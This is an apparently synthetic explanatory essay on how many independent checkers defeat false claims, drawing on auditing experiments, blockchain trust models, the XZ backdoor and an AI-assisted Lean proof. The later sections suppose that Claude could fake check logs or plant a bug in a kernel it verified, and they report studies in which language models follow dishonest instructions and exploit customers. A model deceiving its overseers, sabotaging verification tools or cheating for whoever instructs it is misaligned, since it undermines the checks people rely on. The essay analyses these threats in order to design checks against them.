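Suppose a company makes a false claim that n people can check. Each of them stays silent with probability p, whether from laziness, fear or a bribe, and one valid objection defeats the claim. If they act independently, the claim survives only when all n stay silent, which has probability pⁿ.

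Even unreliable checkers do well in large numbers. If each checker is 90% likely to stay silent about a false claim, the claim has a 35% chance of getting past ten of them and a 0.5% chance of getting past fifty. Twenty-two such checkers are about as good as one auditor who catches 90% of false claims.

A panel that decides by majority vote behaves differently. The table gives the chance that a false claim survives.

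| Who can defeat the claim | Each checker silent 20% of the time | Each checker silent 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A single auditor | 20% | 90% |
| A majority of five | 5.8% | 99.1% |
| Any one of five | 0.03% | 59% |
| Any one of fifty | practically zero | 0.5% |

The majority panel does better than the single auditor when its members usually speak up, but worse when they usually stay silent, because the few honest members are outvoted.

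A company needs one bribe to silence a single auditor and three to win a majority on a panel of five. If a single objection is enough, it has to silence everyone who might run the check. When the check is public, the company can't identify them all, and each additional bribe it offers might reach someone who reports it.

These figures depend heavily on independence. Suppose there is a chance s that something silences everyone at once, such as a bug in software they all use or a threat from an employer they share. The chance that the false claim survives is then

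s + (1 − s)pⁿ

which can't fall below s however large n becomes. If s is 2% and p is 90%, the claim has a 2.5% chance of surviving fifty checkers and a 2% chance of surviving a thousand. Halving s would lower the figure for fifty checkers to 1.5%, which no number of extra people could achieve. Nor is p fixed, since people may check less when they expect others to do it.

### Objections that anyone can test

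If a single objection is enough to defeat a claim, one mistaken or malicious objection can defeat a true claim. If each of fifty checkers independently has a 5% chance of objecting wrongly, a true claim has only an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of being accepted. A company could also block a rival's product just by objecting.

Somebody therefore has to separate valid objections from bad ones. If only one body can do this, the company can ignore the fifty checkers and try to capture that body. If the company has a 10% chance of succeeding, the false claim's chance of surviving goes back up from 0.5% to about 10%. The rule stays strong only if outsiders can check the objections too.

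Some objections meet this condition easily. After Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false Collatz disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, anyone with Lean could run it and see that the kernel was at fault. The referees' doubts about the matroid solution were harder to test, because only specialists could judge whether the missing step was serious. A voter's complaint that a machine printed the wrong name is harder still to test, because nobody else saw which name she chose. Andrew Appel, Richard DeMillo and Philip Stark (2020) call a voting system *contestable* if a wrong result always leaves public evidence that the result is untrustworthy. They argue that ballot-marking devices are not contestable.

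Blockchain designers have thought about the same problem. HackerNoon's *Do Trust Models Deserve Their Title*, a reprint of the 2020 essay "Trust Models" by Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin, defines trust as the use of any assumptions about other people's behaviour. Buterin sorts systems by how many people must behave as expected, out of how many in total. The table applies these categories to checks.

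| Category | Who has to behave as expected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | one particular person or body | a company reporting its score on a private test |
| N of N | everybody | a trial that one dishonest hospital can spoil |
| N/2 of N | about half | a panel of referees that votes |
| Few of N | a small number, whoever they are | the people who look for bugs in a kernel |
| 1 of N | any single person | a public check with testable objections |
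| 0 of N | nobody else | a reader running the check herself |

If the person a user deals with disappears or turns dishonest, she can switch to another in a 1-of-N system but not in a 1-of-1 system. Buterin therefore places 1 of N much closer to 0 of N than to the other categories, even though 1 of N can feel like 1 of 1 to a user, who deals with one person at a time in both.

His example of 1 of N is a *fraud proof*. A service processes transactions away from the main ledger and posts the results there. Anyone who recomputes the results and finds a mistake can submit evidence. The ledger's software checks whether the evidence is valid, so no human judge is needed to reject a bad objection. A result isn't final until people have had time to object, often about a week.

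Buterin also asks what people must be willing to give up for the system to work, and what happens if they aren't. A *safety failure* lets through something the system should have stopped, such as a false theorem or a forged payment, while a *liveness failure* only delays something legitimate. A hospital choosing a dosing system should probably accept many delays to avoid one false approval, but for a film recommender the opposite might be reasonable.

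Even a check that requires trusting none of N people (0 of N) usually depends on a few of N people having caught the bugs in the reader's software. Buterin compares working to remove the last bit of trust elsewhere to fitting a reinforced steel door while leaving the windows open.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The model treats the chance of silence as given, but an experiment in India showed that it depends on who employs the checker. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting factories to submit yearly audits of their emissions. The factories hired and paid the auditors. The safeguards were strict on paper, since an auditor who filed false reports could lose their certification and a factory that broke the limits could face closure. But auditors and factories both told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), less than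 the cost of taking the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to it and left the others under the old rules for comparison.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | the factory | the researchers, at random |
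| Who paid | the factory, about 24,000 rupees on average | a central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | none that the auditors knew of | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | none | in the second year, pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

Engineering colleges that never competed for these audits took the repeat measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Late in the second year, they also visited factories still under the old rules, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with independent readings in both groups.

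Under the old rules, auditors often reported false readings. For particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, they reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of factories as just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), but the repeat measurements put only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

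The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms audited factories in both groups, and the same firm reported higher pollution when it worked under the new rules, so the improvement did not come just from hiring more honest firms. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest factories. These factories faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or power to about one factory in ten.

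Some auditors continued to understate pollution under the new rules. Auditors reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher pay without doing more work if nobody repeated the measurements, and a reputation for leniency would still attract customers if factories chose their own auditors.

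Under a similar scheme for AI, a regulator would draw an evaluator at random from an approved list, pay it from a levy on developers, and have another organisation repeat a fifth of the tests unannounced. In July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI chose the people who investigated its agents and decided which transcripts to give them. METR's report was still highly critical, so being chosen by a company doesn't make an investigator dishonest, but a company that dislikes one report can invite someone else next time.

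The Gujarat scheme would be harder to run for AI. The scheme had 42 audit firms in its first year, and a second team could repeat a measurement by visiting the factory. Only a few organisations can thoroughly test the most capable models, and some of their staff used to work for the developers. A repeat test would also have to use the same version of the model with the same safeguards removed.

### Seeing what the seller did

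Accurate reports mattered in Gujarat partly because the regulator could punish polluters. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested what happens when buyers can see a failure but nobody is held responsible for it. They studied *credence goods*, whose quality the buyer can't fully judge even after receiving them. Car repairs are a common example, because the owner may know the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

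*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports an experiment in which 936 students played buyers and sellers over 16 rounds. Each buyer had either a minor or a major problem, with equal probability, and only the seller could tell which. The seller could provide a cheap treatment, which cost the seller 2 points and fixed only minor problems, or an expensive one, which cost 6 points and fixed both kinds. A fixed problem was worth 10 points to the buyer. The seller announced a price for each treatment, and the buyer then decided whether to trade.

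A dishonest seller could leave a major problem unfixed, provide an expensive treatment for a minor one, or charge for the expensive treatment after providing the cheap one. The experimenters tested two rules to prevent this. Under *liability*, the seller had to provide a treatment that fixed the problem. Under *verifiability*, the buyer could see which treatment she received, so the seller had to charge the price for that treatment. The computer enforced both rules perfectly.

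| Rules in force | Buyers who traded | Major problems left unfixed | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Verifiability only | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Liability only | 82% | impossible | 84% |
| Both | 82% | impossible | 81% |

Liability greatly increased efficiency, meaning the share of possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers achieved, but verifiability made no significant difference to it.

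Economic theory predicted that either rule would be enough. Under verifiability, a seller could charge 6 points for the cheap treatment and 10 for the expensive one. She would make a profit of 4 either way, so she would have no reason to cheat, and buyers would notice this and trade with her. In practice, hardly any sellers set such prices. Their most common choice was 6 and 8, which gave a profit of 4 on the cheap treatment but only 2 on the expensive one, so they earned more by cheating. A buyer with a major problem then often spent 6 points on a treatment that did nothing.

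Competition was no substitute for liability. When buyers could choose among four sellers and remember how each had treated them, but neither liability nor verifiability applied, prices fell and more people traded, yet efficiency was still only 14%. Adding verifiability raised it to 46%, still far below the level under liability. The threat of losing customers, which AI companies sometimes say forces them to be careful, was too weak in this experiment.

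In the experiment, "verifiability" had a much narrower meaning than checking does in this report. Buyers could see what the seller had done but not whether it was what they needed. Attestation similarly shows an AI customer which program answered her question but not whether the answer is right. The experiment therefore doesn't show that checks of correctness are useless.

The experiment also made liability look easier to enforce than it is. The computer prevented sellers from leaving a problem unfixed, but a real court needs evidence that the seller failed. If a bank's AI system turns down a loan, the applicant will find it hard to prove that the decision was wrong without access to the model or the bank's records. Legal responsibility depends on somebody being able to run a check, and the results suggest that a check does little for buyers when the seller faces no consequences.

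Later experiments put AI systems in the seller's place. Alexander Erlei's *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) found that credence-goods markets generally worked better with human experts than with language models, partly because human experts were more generous and customers trusted them more. The language models earned more than the human experts, at their customers' expense.

Erlei also let human experts hand their decisions to a language model and choose its aim. Many had it serve the market as a whole instead of maximising their own income. These markets worked better than purely human ones, but only when customers could see which aim the expert had chosen. The experiment guaranteed that the disclosed aim was the real one. Outside the laboratory, somebody would have to check that a company had given its model the aim it advertised.

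An AI system may also be easier than a person to use for wrongdoing. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues had people instruct either another person or a language model to report results that determined their pay. The language models were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions, and explicit prohibitions reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. Newer models may refuse more often. Even so, a company that replaces fifty employees with copies of a model loses fifty people who might have objected.

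### The German ruling on voting computers

One court has ruled that citizens must be able to run certain checks themselves. In Germany's 2005 federal election, about two million people voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored votes only in electronic memory. A government institute had approved the model, and officials could print the totals when voting ended, but nobody could check whether the machine had recorded a vote correctly. Two voters, Ulrich Wiesner and his father Joachim, challenged the election.

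On 3 March 2009, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the use of these machines had been unconstitutional. It held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without special expertise. Neither official testing nor a long list of security measures could make up for the loss of this ability. The court was especially concerned that a programming error or deliberate manipulation could affect many machines at once. This is the shared fault in the survival model, and every voter and poll worker who relied on the machines would have missed it.

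The court let the election stand because it had seen no evidence that the machines had miscounted and thought it more important to preserve the elected parliament. It did not ban all electronic voting, and said that a machine could meet the requirement by also producing a paper record that people could check. It accepted that other constitutional interests, such as ballot secrecy, could justify some exceptions to openness.

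Anyone may watch paper ballots being counted at a German polling station, and following the count requires only the ability to read and add. A zero-knowledge proof that a computer had counted correctly would probably not meet this standard on its own, because very few voters could judge the verifier's code.

The ruling concerns elections, where the losers also have to be able to accept the result. Holding every protein design or weather forecast to the same standard would be impractical. But governments are starting to use AI to help decide who gets a visa or a benefit, and a legal right to appeal is of little use to a person if only the system's supplier can find out why she was refused. For some of these decisions, it may be better to have a person apply simple published rules, even if an AI system would be slightly more accurate.

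### Who controls the tools

When thousands of people can run a check, someone who wants a false claim to pass may do better to capture the tools they all use than the people themselves. The computer scientist Ken Thompson showed how in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". He altered a compiler, which turns source code into a program that can run, so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the login program. He also made it add both alterations whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. He could then delete both alterations from the source code, so that anyone who inspected it would find nothing wrong.

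David A. Wheeler later showed that an independent tool can expose such a trick. An inspector compiles the suspect compiler's published source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been altered and compiling always gives the same output, the final program matches the suspect compiler bit for bit. A hidden alteration would make the two differ. The check works even if neither compiler is perfect, as long as nobody has tampered with both in the same way.

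An attacker can also win control of a tool by being helpful. In 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing to XZ Utils, a compression tool that many servers depend on. Its overworked maintainer gradually handed over control of new releases. In early 2024, Jia Tan published two versions with a backdoor that would have let the attacker break into many of those servers. People reading the code in the project's public repository would have missed it, because a crucial part was only in the release files.

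Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils and published the evidence on 29 March 2024. Other people could confirm it immediately, and they withdrew the bad versions before most servers had installed them. Although thousands of engineers could have found the backdoor, only Freund did, and it might have gone unnoticed for years if it had been slightly faster.

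Lean's users have similar dependencies. A small group decides what goes into the official kernel, and another decides which definitions Mathlib adopts. The Lean and Mathlib communities maintain these tools and also certified the Riemann proof, with the endorsement of the non-profit Lean FRO. Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, works for Amazon Web Services, and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. The tools are open to inspection, and there is no sign that these ties influenced the verdict, but anyone counting independent checkers should know about them.

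Lean's developers have made it easier to use checkers they didn't write. De Moura explains that Lean now comes with four kernels in addition to the official one, and a single command runs a proof through all of them. The command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption instead of risking a wrong answer. De Moura asks users to tell his team if the kernels disagree. But a user who gets all the kernels from one download is relying on whoever controls that download. For an important result, she can build them separately from their own source code.

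Having many kernels also matters less if hardly anyone can understand them. Vitalik Buterin argues in a post from his vitalik.eth account that even a system run by hundreds of thousands of computers is not trustless if it consists of a vast amount of code and doctoral-level cryptography, because its users must trust the few people who can understand it. Lean's developers are simplifying the rules that a kernel has to implement, which should let more people write one and make existing ones easier to review.

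Hardware is the hardest part to replace. Buzzard needed a machine from Anthropic to compile the company's Fermat proof, and a handful of companies make the processors and rent out most of the large computers. Running a proof-checking kernel on chips from two manufacturers gives some protection, because an error or alteration in one is unlikely to appear in the other. Attestation lacks this protection because only a chip's manufacturer can vouch for the chip's key.

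### When Claude wrote the proof and helped check it

This worry is sharper for the Riemann proof because one company's AI, Anthropic's Claude, took part at almost every stage. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the search for the proof. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced" him near the finish. Claude also wrote con-leche, the fastest kernel to accept the whole proof in the MIT checks, and the proof that con-leche is sound. Sutherland ran those checks using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

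If the proof had been false and Claude had faked a log from the MIT checks to hide this, the fake would not have worked for long. Sutherland published the exported proof, the logs and a hash for each of the 175,187 compiled files, so other people could find any discrepancy by comparing their own results with these. Dozens of people produced the same export file.

Planting a bug in con-leche would also have been difficult. Claude would have needed either a false proof of con-leche's soundness that Lean's official kernel accepted, or a soundness theorem that was weaker than it appeared. Only people who read the theorem and its definitions can catch the second trick, so it helps to have more people read them.

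The verdict would stand even without con-leche, because Lean's official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean also accepted the original proof, and all three existed before Claude wrote con-leche. A false proof would have had to exploit a bug in each of them. This is conceivable after the Collatz disproof, but developers had fixed the bugs behind it by November, and everyone looking for such bugs would have had to miss a new set.

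Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless somebody explicitly asked it to, and he attributes contrary reports to publicity stunts. This is only moderately reassuring, because an agent that succeeded would be harder to notice.

Claude may have blind spots that affect both its proofs and its reviews of kernels. Searches by people and by other companies' models can help find what it misses. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had helped find one of the summer's kernel bugs, and OpenAI would gain much attention by exposing a flaw in Anthropic's most famous result. Rivalry between developers gives outsiders some checkers who are very unlikely to accept Anthropic's word out of loyalty.

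The next verified kernel will raise the same question. De Moura expects a soundness proof for lean4lean within months, which would be especially valuable because lean4lean follows the official kernel closely. Breitner mentions rumours that the theoretical part is complete but unpublished, and that only AI has worked it out. If Claude wrote that proof too, Lean would have three verified kernels whose proofs or code were all written with AI help, perhaps from the same model family. A proof by a different company's model, or by a person, would make the three more independent.

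Human understanding of the Riemann proof would provide a different safeguard, because a number theorist who followed the argument would not share a kernel's programming errors and might notice if a step proved something impossible. Sutherland told reporters that much work remained to understand the mathematical details. The existing evidence for this theorem is already strong enough that human review is very unlikely to overturn the result. The evidence is much weaker for an obscure theorem that a single AI system has proved and checked and that nobody else has taken an interest in.

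### Does openness make experts worse?

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022) that demands for public checking can do serious damage. He builds on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that people who must justify themselves in public will invent reasons the public can accept. Nguyen points out that an expert's real reasons are often impossible to explain to somebody without her training. If she may only act in ways she can justify to outsiders, she will stop using part of her expertise.

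Suppose an experienced nurse thinks a patient looks wrong, although every monitor reading is normal. She may be right without being able to say why. A hospital that requires a measurable reason for each call to a doctor will more easily catch nurses who waste doctors' time, but it will also teach good nurses to ignore what they notice. Nguyen makes a similar point about communities whose members share an understanding that outsiders lack. He argues that in both cases openness reduces both corruption and expertise.

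There is evidence that public measurement can change experts' behaviour for the worse. In the 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published the death rates of heart surgeons' patients. David Dranove and colleagues (2003) concluded that surgeons and hospitals responded by choosing healthier patients for bypass operations, and that sicker patients did worse as a result. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but doctors could see signs of risk that the adjustment missed.

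AI research has equally tempting numbers, such as Meta's count of verified declarations from its flawed textbook translations. A mathematics department that judged its staff by the number of theorems a kernel had accepted would probably get thousands of easy theorems. Its best mathematician might have spent the year finding the right definition, but that work wouldn't raise the count because a kernel can't check whether a definition is the right one.

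Nguyen's argument is weaker against a check that doesn't examine the expert's reasons. Lean can check a proof that a mathematician found by following a hunch she couldn't defend to anyone. Likewise, a chemist can choose a molecule by intuition and let another laboratory measure whether it works. Public checks of the finished result may even protect unusual experts, since an unknown researcher with a correct formal proof doesn't have to persuade a journal editor that she is worth reading.

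There is also an option between secrecy and full public justification. When the relevant reasons are too technical for the public, experts from another institution can examine them. In the Gujarat experiment, expert colleges repeated the readings, which most citizens could not have done. The public could usefully check simpler facts, namely who had chosen the auditors, who had paid them, and how often a second measurement agreed with the first. Outside review does not solve the problem of a prejudice shared by a whole profession, since the outside experts would probably share it too.

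Nguyen accepts that unsupervised experts can be biased or corrupt, and sees a painful compromise between scrutiny and expertise as unavoidable. The compromise is easier for a theorem than for a nurse's judgement, because a proof assistant's kernel can test the whole claim. A hospital could record the nurse's unexplained warnings and later compare them with what happened to the patients. It would learn whether her intuition was reliable without requiring her to explain it, but it would have to avoid turning her score into a target.
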